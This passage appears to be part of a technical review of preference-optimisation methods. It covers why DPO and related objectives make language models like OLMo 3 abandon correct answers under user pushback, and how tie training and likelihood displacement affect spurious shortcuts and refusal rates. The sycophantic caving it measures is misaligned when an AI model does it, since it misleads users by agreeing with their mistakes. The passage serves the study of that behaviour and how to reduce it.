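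SFT raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by 8.8 points, 46% of DPO's increase, and every other contrastive objective raised it at least as much as DPO did. The increase from SFT is surprising because the answers it trained on show no sycophancy. It also took the model above the 13.6% rate of Qwen3 32B, the main source of the chosen answers, though models with higher rates may have written some of the others.

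The last column matters because the rates leave out answers without a readable letter. The APO-Down result is close to meaningless, since about half of its second answers are missing and it repeated its correct first answer on only 55% of the questions. The problem is smaller for the other methods. If every missing answer counted as standing firm, and the missing answers were spread evenly over the pushbacks, KTO's rate would be about 29% and IPO's about 31%, both still well above SFT's.

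SFT's learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, five times DPO's $10^{-6}$. DPO made one pass through the data, and the paper lists no other number of passes for SFT. With an Adam-type optimiser, SFT could therefore move the model about five times as far, so too little SFT is not the obvious explanation for the gap. DPO clearly had enough training to change the model, whereas in the Scale AI experiment it may barely have changed it.

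Even with a higher learning rate, SFT may not have come close to its optimum, and Blank and colleagues don't report trying several rates. Each row of the table also describes a single trained model. A better comparison would vary the learning rate for both methods and compare each model's sycophancy with its benchmark gains.

ORPO is the most interesting case because it includes the SFT loss. In the experiments on refusals and code completion it behaved much like SFT, which suggested that imitation restrains a contrastive method. Here its rate of sycophantic agreement was 44.1%, more than twice SFT's, and almost none of its answers were missing. Imitating the chosen answers therefore didn't stop the model from learning the difference between the teachers. One explanation is that the SFT term only constrains behaviour that the chosen answers contain. It limits refusals and run-on code because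 each chosen answer shows what to write and where to stop, but no chosen answer shows how to respond when a user wrongly objects.

ORPO's learning rate was $8\times10^{-6}$, higher than SFT's and eight times DPO's, so stronger training may explain part of its lead over both. Running ORPO without the contrastive term, which is SFT at the same learning rate, would show how much. DPO and SimPO had no imitation term in these runs, so a contrastive term alone is enough to produce most of the effect.

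### Looking for the signal in the data

Blank and colleagues found no examples that would have taught the model to cave in, so a developer could not fix the problem by deleting them. Only 4% of the dataset consists of conversations with more than one turn. They searched these for users correcting the model, first with keywords and then with an automated rater, and found 11 that involved a factual correction. In all 11, both the chosen and the rejected answer went along with the user's request, and the chosen one was better for other reasons.

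They next tried a filter based on the model's internal activations. They measured how DPO had shifted these activations on the test questions, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, removing the 30,000 pairs that this kind of filter ranked highest eliminated 63% of the behaviour. Here, removing 60,000 pairs had little effect.

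A third attempt did the opposite and tried to select the most sycophantic pairs. The researchers gave the model a system prompt telling it to yield to social pressure, then scored each pair by how much the prompt made the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones. With more aggressive settings, the difference was under 3 points. The method can work, since it succeeded on an older preference dataset that did not use delta learning.

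The number of pairs had a much clearer effect. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning data caved 14.3% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. The models' ability to rank the pairs improved in a similar pattern. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, and that sycophancy is "a feature of the method itself".

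They also note that 75,000 delta-learning pairs are enough to match the official DPO model, so a developer could remove over 70% of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy, but only if nearly all the remaining pairs were delta-learning pairs.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, with similar results. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 pairs with an improved probe lowered sycophancy only slightly. The words that activated the probe most strongly looked much like those that activated a random probe.

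They did find a way to prevent the effect without changing the data. They identified a direction in the model's activations that separates sycophantic replies from others, and added a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big].$$

Here $\nu$ estimates how much the margin between the chosen and rejected answers depends on that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best version kept sycophancy near the SFT checkpoint's level while preserving DPO's gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

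This weakens the claim that sycophancy is a feature of the method. DPO's loss permits solutions that are equally useful and less sycophantic, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Lowering the learning rate is no substitute, since Fel and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from the preference data.

### Does the data teach that agreement is good?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a different explanation. Raters may prefer answers that support the user's view, even when it is false. A reward model trained on their choices then learns to score agreement higher, and training the language model to maximise that score makes agreement more common.

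Their analysis has two parts. The first takes the reward as given. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with a fraction $p$ of the time. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over answers that correct the user. After optimisation, the agreement rate changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1-m_0).$$

For example, with $p=0.2$, $m_1=2$ and $m_0=1$, the normaliser is 1.2 and agreement rises from 20% to 33%. If the reference model never agrees, the factor $p(1-p)$ is zero and agreement stays at zero.

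The second part asks where such a reward comes from. Only pairs that set an agreeing answer $y_1$ against a correcting answer $y_0$ can teach a model to favour one group over the other. Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs by the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative $B(x)$. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairings and 1% of the time in the rest, they win 54% overall, but $B(x)$ is about −0.09 because the lopsided losses in that last tenth outweigh the narrow wins.

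Real reward models often give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing such mistakes, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

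Blank and colleagues tested whether this could explain their result. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how far each answer in the 259,786 OLMo 3 pairs endorsed the user's view, without being shown which answer was chosen. The table covers pairs in which exactly one answer agreed with the user.

| User's view | Pairs with one agreeing answer | Agreeing answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Can't be verified | 822 | 49.6% |
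| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

The labels reward agreement with true beliefs and penalise agreement with false ones, as a developer would want. A win rate of 10.6% can't be converted exactly into $B(x)$, but it corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1, far from the positive value the theory requires. In the delta-learning half of the data, each label depended only on which model wrote the answer, so there were also no raters who might like being agreed with.

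This rules out the second part of Shapira and colleagues' account for this dataset, at least in its simple form. The first part still applies, because sycophancy can only rise if training rewards giving in to the user more than maintaining a position. But that preference must have a source other than the labels on agreeing answers, and the best candidate so far is the difference between the teachers. The account remains plausible for preferences collected from people.

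### Tülu 3 and pushback that names an answer

DPO does not always increase sycophantic agreement. In the official Tülu 3 8B model, it fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Tülu 3's preference data came from a pool of models with GPT-based judging, so Blank and colleagues replaced that data with two datasets that use delta learning. One was OLMo 3's full DPO dataset, about half of which is delta-learning pairs. The other kept Tülu 3's prompts but used answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

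They also tested all their models on six pushbacks that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The two kinds of pushback gave opposite results for Tülu 3.

| Tülu 3 8B | Pushback names no answer | Pushback names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After DPO on OLMo 3's data | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| After DPO on Qwen3 answers to Tülu 3 prompts | 27.0% | 59.7% |

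Both replacement datasets more than doubled the rate when the pushback named no answer, but lowered it by more than 10 points when the pushback named one, about as much as the official data did. The choice of pushback changed the order of the models here, whereas Blank and colleagues report that it mostly preserves the order and so doesn't affect their findings.

The OLMo 3 7B result is inconclusive because the model already followed a named wrong answer 97.5% of the time before DPO, so its rate could hardly rise. The log-ratio is also of little help. Qwen3 0.6B follows named wrong answers slightly more often than Qwen3 32B (59.1% against 54.0%), so preferring the 0.6B model's answers should, if anything, have raised the student's rate. But when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, OLMo 3's rate fell to 81.7%.

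*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar split among eleven frontier models. Their ranking when faced with a stated opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when faced with an objection that offered no alternative. The evidence from Blank and colleagues concerns only the second kind of pressure, so it may not extend to sycophancy in general.

### What other tests find at each training stage

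Several groups have since measured sycophancy across training stages, and most find a smaller role for preference optimisation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three benchmarks on three open models. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3 7B's score rose on all three benchmarks, but only by 2 to 4 points. On the benchmark closest to Blank and colleagues' test, in which users press their objection with increasingly detailed arguments, it rose from 60.5% to 63.8%.

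Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible. But their evidence is about whole training stages, each with its own data. OLMo 3's SFT stage used about 17 times as many examples as its DPO stage, so SFT could have a large total effect even if each example had a small one. They also found that chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three model families. This difference might be the faint signal that other searches missed, but the highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

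The bare objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" gives results closer to those of Blank and colleagues. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly kept their answers before fine-tuning, while every fine-tuned model gave in more often. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. SFT can introduce the habit, and whether DPO then reduces or increases it varies with the training recipe.

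An average can also hide a change in which questions a model gives in on. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave the model a verdict on each of 240 moral scenarios and then had the user object. Between the pretrained and final models, OLMo 3 7B Instruct became less likely to abandon the verdict, while the Think version, trained to reason at length, became more likely to. The average changes were modest, at most about 15 points.

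The pattern across scenarios changed much more. After controlling for each checkpoint's answers without pressure, the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint explained 53% of the remaining variation in how the finished model responded to pressure on each scenario, while its DPO checkpoint explained 92%.

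## Training on equally good answers to weaken a shortcut

Removing suspicious pairs did little to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3, and a length penalty only corrects for a feature that the developer has named in advance. Moya and colleagues instead propose adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature to the preference data, with the winner of each pair labelled at random. They call these pairs ties and the method tie training. The DPO loss stays the same.

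### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Theorem 4.1 established that DPO's optimum generally gives spurious features some weight. Theorem 5.3 concerns what happens when a model trained on one distribution of pairs, $P$, meets another, $Q$, in which the spurious feature no longer goes with quality. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average of $\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ on pairs from $Q$, so that higher is better. Training on $n$ pairs from $P$ gives parameters $\hat\theta$, unlimited data from $P$ would give $\theta_P$, and the best parameters for $Q$ are $\theta_Q$. With high probability,

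$$J_Q(\theta_Q)-J_Q(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q)-J_Q(\theta_P)}_{\text{shift}}\;+\;\underbrace{\kappa\,\Gamma_n}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The estimation term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a small constant due to regularisation. The shift term doesn't contain $n$ at all.

In the earlier 60/40 example, DPO's optimum gives the closing phrase an implicit reward of 0.81. The model's loss at that optimum is 0.654, slightly better than the 0.693 of a model that guesses. If the pattern reverses after training, the same model's loss is 0.816, which is worse than guessing. Collecting more of the original data would only make the estimate of 0.81 more precise.

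The same argument applies to SFT, which would still settle on 60% with unlimited data, so the theorem doesn't set the two methods apart.

Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on a small neural network trained with the DPO loss. Its inputs mixed causal and spurious features so that the network couldn't tell them apart directly. When the spurious features pointed to the worse item, accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The test was severe because, judging by the listed settings, one spurious feature predicted quality better than the causal features did. It was six times the hidden quality score plus a little noise, while each causal feature was the score plus much more noise.

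### How a random label reduces the weight

For the egg question, a tied pair could be the six-minute answer with the closing phrase and the same answer without it. A coin flip determines which version to label as chosen.

A random label might seem to teach nothing, but DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Suppose the model's implicit reward is 0.81 higher for the version with the phrase. If the coin picks that version, the pair pushes the phrase's weight up with a strength of 0.31. If it picks the other, the pair pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.69. Over many ties the net push is downward until the gap reaches zero, where the pushes cancel. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie with gap $m$ is

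$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. Both versions give the same cooking time, so the tie does not pull on the weight for correctness.

How much the spurious weight shrinks depends on the number of ties and on how strongly their answers differ. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixed dataset, $\lambda_0$ the average squared difference in the feature within ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same quantity within ties. Under the small-margin approximation, and if all spurious features vary equally,

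$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

In the linear simulations, $\sigma^2$ was five times $\lambda_0$. With 10% ties the formula gives $0.9/(0.9+0.5)=64\%$ of the original weight, and with 30% ties it gives $0.7/(0.7+1.5)=32\%$. The measured weights followed the formula. If the ties differed no more than ordinary pairs did, 30% ties would leave 70% of the weight.

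Adding ties to the closing-phrase dataset might do little to change what a model writes. Here $\lambda_0=0.52$, and $\sigma^2=1$ if every tie pairs an answer that has the phrase with one that doesn't. With 30% ties, the exact optimum for the implicit reward gap falls from 0.81 to 0.43, close to what the formula predicts. For a model that starts out using the phrase 50% of the time, use after training falls from 69% to 61% with $\beta=1$, but only from 99.97% to 98.6% with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, about 90% of the pairs would have to be ties to bring use down to 60%. The tie-training experiments measure which answer or option a model prefers, not how often a feature would appear in its writing.

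Ties also pull the model back towards the reference model's habits, including any learned from SFT. In KTO, the desirable and undesirable labels from ties cancel out, so the majority among the ordinary pairs still determines whether the model learns to use the phrase. Its use of the phrase would still rise towards 100%, but more slowly.

In the neural-network test, when ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy with the spurious features reversed rose from about 25% to about 70%, although ties had little effect in small datasets. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features favoured the better item and pairs where they favoured the worse one fell from 70 points but was still about 45. The 45-point gap and the 70% accuracy must come from different test pairs, because adding 45 points to 70% would put accuracy on the favourable pairs above 100%.

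### Choosing a hotel

Moya and colleagues built an artificial hotel task for a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model reads a description of a user and two hotels, then answers "Which of these two options is the better choice for the user?" Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determine the right answer. Seven other attributes have no bearing on it, but in training they were almost always more attractive for the better hotel.

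The table shows a complete pair from a later version of the task, along with an altered copy of the preferred hotel. The preferred hotel and its copy form a tie.

| | Preferred hotel | Rejected hotel | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per night | $101 | $452 | $101 |
| Distance | 5.7 miles | 9.0 miles | 5.7 miles |
| Stars | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Building age | 19 years | 50 years | 41 years |
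| Renovated | 2015 | 2000 | 2004 |
| Chain tier | Standard | Budget | Budget |
| Lobby, square feet | 3,358 | 550 | 1,362 |
| Employees | 130 | 12 | 46 |
| Floor | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Street number | 6387 | 211 | 1998 |

The date of a hotel's last renovation is a spurious attribute here because the experimenters' formula for quality leaves it out, though a real traveller might care about it.

In the original version, a tie consisted of two different hotels of nearly equal quality. In an informative tie, one randomly chosen hotel received the most attractive spurious attributes and the other received the least attractive. In a non-informative tie, the spurious attributes followed quality as usual, so they were nearly the same for both hotels. The researchers trained models with DPO for one pass, either on 5,000 ordinary pairs alone or on those pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the mixed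 dataset. They then tested the models with the training correlation between spurious attributes and quality intact, removed and reversed.

| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
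| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The 74.0% looks slightly wrong, because overall accuracy should lie between the accuracies for the two answer options, which the paper gives as 74.5% and 77.8%. The main result doesn't depend on this figure. Models trained with ordinary DPO learned to rely on attributes unrelated to quality, and training on ties weakened that reliance without lowering accuracy on the original distribution.

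The model trained with informative ties still relied somewhat on the spurious attributes. It lost almost 10 points when the correlation disappeared, whereas a model that ignored those attributes should do about equally well on all three tests. The reversed test probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. In that test, the attributes favour the wrong hotel more strongly as the difference in quality grows, so going from weighting quality slightly less than appearance to slightly more can take a model from getting most pairs wrong to getting most right. With the correlation removed, all four kinds of tie data gave accuracies within about two points of one another.

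Reversed accuracy also depended on the share of ties in the data. Averaged over five training seeds, it was 64.1% without ties, 75.5% when ties made up a tenth of the data and 86.4% when they made up half.

### What an SFT run would add

The hotel experiment had no SFT run, so it can't show whether DPO is unusually vulnerable. There is reason to expect SFT to learn the same shortcut. If the model answers with just the name of an option, there are only two plausible answers, A and B. When A is correct, the SFT loss is

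$$-\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x)=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\big).$$

This is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives the two options equal probability. Training on ties with random labels should therefore help SFT too. This fits Jia and Wu's experiment with reward labels in the prompt, in which SFT followed the false cue even more than DPO did.

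If SFT also fell to about 64% on the reversed test, that would suggest the shortcut comes from the data rather than from contrasting good and bad answers. If SFT scored much higher, that would be evidence for a difference between the methods, provided both had learned the original task equally well. Scores for the untrained model would also help, because Llama may already associate large lobbies and recent renovations with good hotels.

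### Could the gain come from extra training?

The models trained with ties saw about 2,100 ties on top of the same 5,000 ordinary pairs, so they had 43% more training. The researchers give two reasons to doubt that the extra training explains the gain. Adding more ordinary pairs made no difference in the neural-network test, and informative ties beat the same number of non-informative ones on the hotel task, by 87% to 77%.

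The comparison between kinds of tie is better evidence because it uses the same language model and task. But it shows a clear difference only on the reversed test. With the correlation removed, the scores were 83% and 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. A simple control would be a standard DPO run with another 2,100 ordinary pairs.

### When the judge can't see quality

A judge who can't see true quality can't be sure that two answers are equally good. Suppose a judge likes the phrase "Hope this helps!" and rates two answers as equal when the one with the phrase is slightly less accurate. Training on random labels for such pairs would teach the model to be indifferent between the two answers, so it would give up as much accuracy for friendliness as the judge does.

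The researchers accept that tie training can't make a model better than the best available judge, but they argue that it can still weaken a model's reliance on features that fool a quick judgement and not a careful one. They also argue that asking a judge to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers would be riskier than picking one at random, because superficial features are most likely to sway a judge in such close cases and don't affect a random choice.

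The two answers don't have to be exactly equal in quality. In linear simulations, Moya and colleagues used near-ties in which the quality difference had a variance of 0.1 and the spurious difference had a variance of 5. The spurious weights still shrank almost as the theory predicts. However, the quality differences were independent of the spurious differences, so the simulations didn't include the errors of a biased judge, which would correlate with the spurious feature.

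### Choosing which ties to use

In *Selective Tie Learning*, a paper from October 2026, Moya and colleagues look for the ties that reduce a shortcut most. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward. Otherwise the gradient of its loss, averaged over both labels, is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward gap and $d$ is the difference in spurious features. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which reduces the gap. The push is roughly proportional to the gap when the gap is small, and levels off when it is large.

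They test two ways to rank the candidates, both using a model already trained on the ordinary pairs. Influence selection estimates how much each tie would lower the model's overall reliance on spurious features once DPO has readjusted the other weights. This is the best ranking when the ties have little total weight, but it requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Margin selection keeps the ties with the largest gaps, whichever version the model prefers. Under a Gaussian assumption about the ties, it is on average the best rule that uses only the gaps.

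The language-model tests used a modified hotel task, in which the answer was a complete hotel profile and the spurious attributes tracked quality 85% of the time. A model was right if its implicit reward ranked the better hotel higher, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The tests also included the emoji task, whose planted cue likewise reverses at test time. The table gives Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on the reversed tests.

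| Ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500, selected at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500, with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel score was 30.5%. Extra training can't explain the advantage of the selected ties over the random ones, because both runs used 500 ties. Influence selection did about as well as margin selection on hotels and slightly worse on emojis, so its extra computation brought no clear benefit.

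When trained with all 2,000 ties, the hotel model scored 97.9% with the correlation intact, 95.8% with it removed and 95.3% with it reversed. These scores are close to what a model without the shortcut would achieve. The emoji model's accuracy still varied much more, at 92.6%, 84.0% and 75.5%, and was 3.5 points lower on the original distribution than when trained without ties.

Adding ties after DPO had finished worked less well than including them from the start. On hotels, continuing from the trained model with all 2,000 ties raised accuracy without the correlation from 73.4% to 86.9%. But $E_{\text{cf}}$, which directly measures reliance on the spurious attributes, rose from 27.4 to 32.8. Restarting from the original model with the same data reduced $E_{\text{cf}}$ to 0.48. A developer who discovers a shortcut after DPO may therefore have to repeat that stage.

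Using a larger model did not reduce reliance on the shortcut. In a single run on the hotel task, Qwen3-4B scored 12.7% on the reversed test after ordinary DPO, compared with 30.5% for Llama. Qwen3-4B scored about 82% when trained with all the ties.

These tasks had no SFT run either, although one would be more informative here than in the original hotel task. SFT would learn both the low prices and the large lobbies in the preferred profiles, while DPO would learn how the preferred profiles differ from the rejected ones. The three tests could show which method gives more weight to appearance relative to quality.

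### Labelling ties in reverse

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, work with ties that arise by accident. They teach a model new facts by training it on synthetic documents, then use DPO to help it recall them. The chosen answer is a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same question. The model's answer was also correct in about two thirds of the pairs for QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and in 85% of those for AToKE, which covers facts that change over time, such as a footballer's current and former clubs. When both answers are correct, DPO makes the rejected one less likely because of its style.

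A language model checks whether each rejected answer is factually correct. Pairs with a wrong rejected answer keep their labels, and the rest have theirs swapped so that training favours the model's own correct answer. Each swapped pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. With two unswapped pairs and three swapped ones, that weight is $2/3$. If the style difference is the same in every pair, the total push on style is $2-3\times\tfrac23=0$. Giving the swapped pairs random labels instead would only weaken the push from the unswapped pairs.

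The cancellation is guaranteed only at the start of training. Suppose style adds $S$ to the margin between the reference answer and the model's own, and facts add $F$ in pairs where the model was wrong. The pushes on style balance when

$$\sigma(-F-S)=\sigma(S),$$

so $S=-F/2$. At the start, both are zero. As the model learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, $F$ grows and the balance point moves towards the style of the model's own answers.

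This calculation would predict longer outputs for QuALITY, where the model's own answers were two to three and a half times as long as the reference answers. During training, the average output grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the end, when 14% of answers ran past 1,000 words. Many of these repeated the same sentence. Yamamoto and Kawahara had already excluded the end-of-answer token from the loss because earlier models didn't stop writing.

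The next table compares their method with others. The QuALITY runs all used the same learning rate.

| Method | QuALITY, best checkpoint | QuALITY, final | AToKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% | 73.8% |
| IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% | not tested |
| KTO | 56.1% | 54.5% | not tested |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% | not tested |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% | 98.2% |

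Most of the gain on QuALITY disappeared by the end of training. Over three training seeds, the method averaged 58.6% at its best checkpoint but only 56.8% at the end, barely above the starting model and below SamPO's single run. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the same questions also inflates the reported score of any method whose scores fluctuate.

The AToKE result is stronger, although it comes from one seed. The ranking was the same for two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B. Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's score by 36 points but Gemma's by only 1. The rejected answers were correct 87% of the time for Qwen and 27% for Gemma, which supports the idea that DPO lowers scores by making correct answers less likely.

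The researchers didn't try random labels on the same ties, so they can't say whether reversing the labels was necessary. They also didn't run SFT on the reference answers from the preference data. SFT has no term that lowers the probability of the model's own correct answers, so it might have avoided the problem without a judge.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most repairs require the developer to know which shortcuts to look for. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) presents a method for reducing shortcuts in reward learning, but its current implementation uses prior knowledge of specific shortcuts, such as length, tone and sycophancy. The paper leaves automatic detection of subtler shortcuts to future work and warns that extracting features with language models can be costly.

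Tie training doesn't need such a list in principle, because a tie can weaken any feature that differs between its two answers. The hotel and emoji experiments don't show this, though, because they varied features that the researchers had planted. RRM, an earlier method for reward models, makes ties without knowing the spurious feature by pairing two answers written for other prompts. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because the answers also differ in content, so training on them can change the weights on quality.

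Delta-learning data would be useful for testing the broader claim. A developer could find prompts that the stronger and weaker teachers answer equally well, then choose the winner of each pair at random. If the theory carries over, this should weaken the student's reliance on many of the cues that reveal which teacher wrote an answer, perhaps including whatever makes the student more sycophantic.

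## Other explanations for the difference between the methods

Tie training and the worked calculation are both based on the assumption that a shortcut comes from differences between chosen and rejected answers. In this contrast account, DPO exaggerates those differences, while SFT copies whatever the chosen answers contain. But SFT and DPO can also differ in experiments for other reasons. DPO can move probability to answers that are neither chosen nor rejected, SFT may learn differently because it trains the model to reproduce whole answers, and one method may have had more training than the other.

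### How a chosen answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

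Yin and colleagues' three-answer example shows that DPO's loss allows displacement, but not why training would cause it. If a model could adjust each answer's score separately, DPO would always make the chosen answer more likely. Displacement happens because the scores of different answers depend on the same parameters.

Suppose a model can reply "Never", "No" or "Yes", which score 2, 1 and −1 for negation. Training can change only the model's weight on this score, which sets how strongly it favours negative replies. The only preference pair ranks "No" above "Never". The DPO column shows the model after the weight has fallen by 1, and the SFT column shows the optimum for SFT on "No".

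| Reply | Negation | Before | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 60% | 21% | 69% |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 10% | 1% | 21% |
| Yes | −1 | 30% | 78% | 10% |

This model can make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by becoming less negative, which also makes "Yes" more likely. With more DPO training, the probability of "Yes" would approach 100%. SFT makes both "No" and "Never" more likely.

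Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They ran SFT on the preferred one-word replies to prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo 1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama 3 8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to other spellings of "Yes".

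Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from models that already refused most of them, then used DPO to train the models to favour refusals. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and no pair ranked a harmful answer above a refusal, so labels that favoured harmful answers can't explain the drop.

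### Which pairs cause displacement

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for when the chosen answer loses probability. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that the loss puts on raising the first and lowering the second. A small training step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

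$$d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle.$$

The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen answer's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. DPO weights them equally, so the chosen answer loses probability whenever $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle>\|s_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be larger. For "No" and "Never", the gradients at the start are 0.5 and 1.5, so the condition holds (0.75 > 0.25).

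Razin and colleagues arrived at a similar expression by another route. Their CHES score uses the vectors with which the model represents an answer internally. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

Three models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different similarity scores. Groups with higher scores always led to larger falls in the chosen answers' log-probabilities, while the groups with the lowest scores led to rises. Edit distance, a simpler measure of similarity, did not predict these falls. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made refusals more common. Training on the full dataset with an added SFT loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised refusal rates less.

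### Where the probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect". Pushing down one token raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token's score rises the most. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the chosen token 9% and the rejected token 1%. A step of size 1 that only pushes down the rejected token changes these to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The chosen token loses about half its probability, even though the rejected token started at only 1%.

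At the first token where the two answers differ, DPO also raises the probability of the chosen token, which can cancel this effect. Later tokens in the two answers come after different text, so the cancellation is incomplete.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples from HH or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Most of the DPO runs described so far lasted one to three passes, so the effect may have been weaker in them. Longer SFT before DPO made the chosen answers' probability fall further.

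The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland tried running SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, which weakened the effect. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model's win rate against the standard version was 47% before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, it rose from 47% to 60%.

### Does displacement explain the shortcuts?

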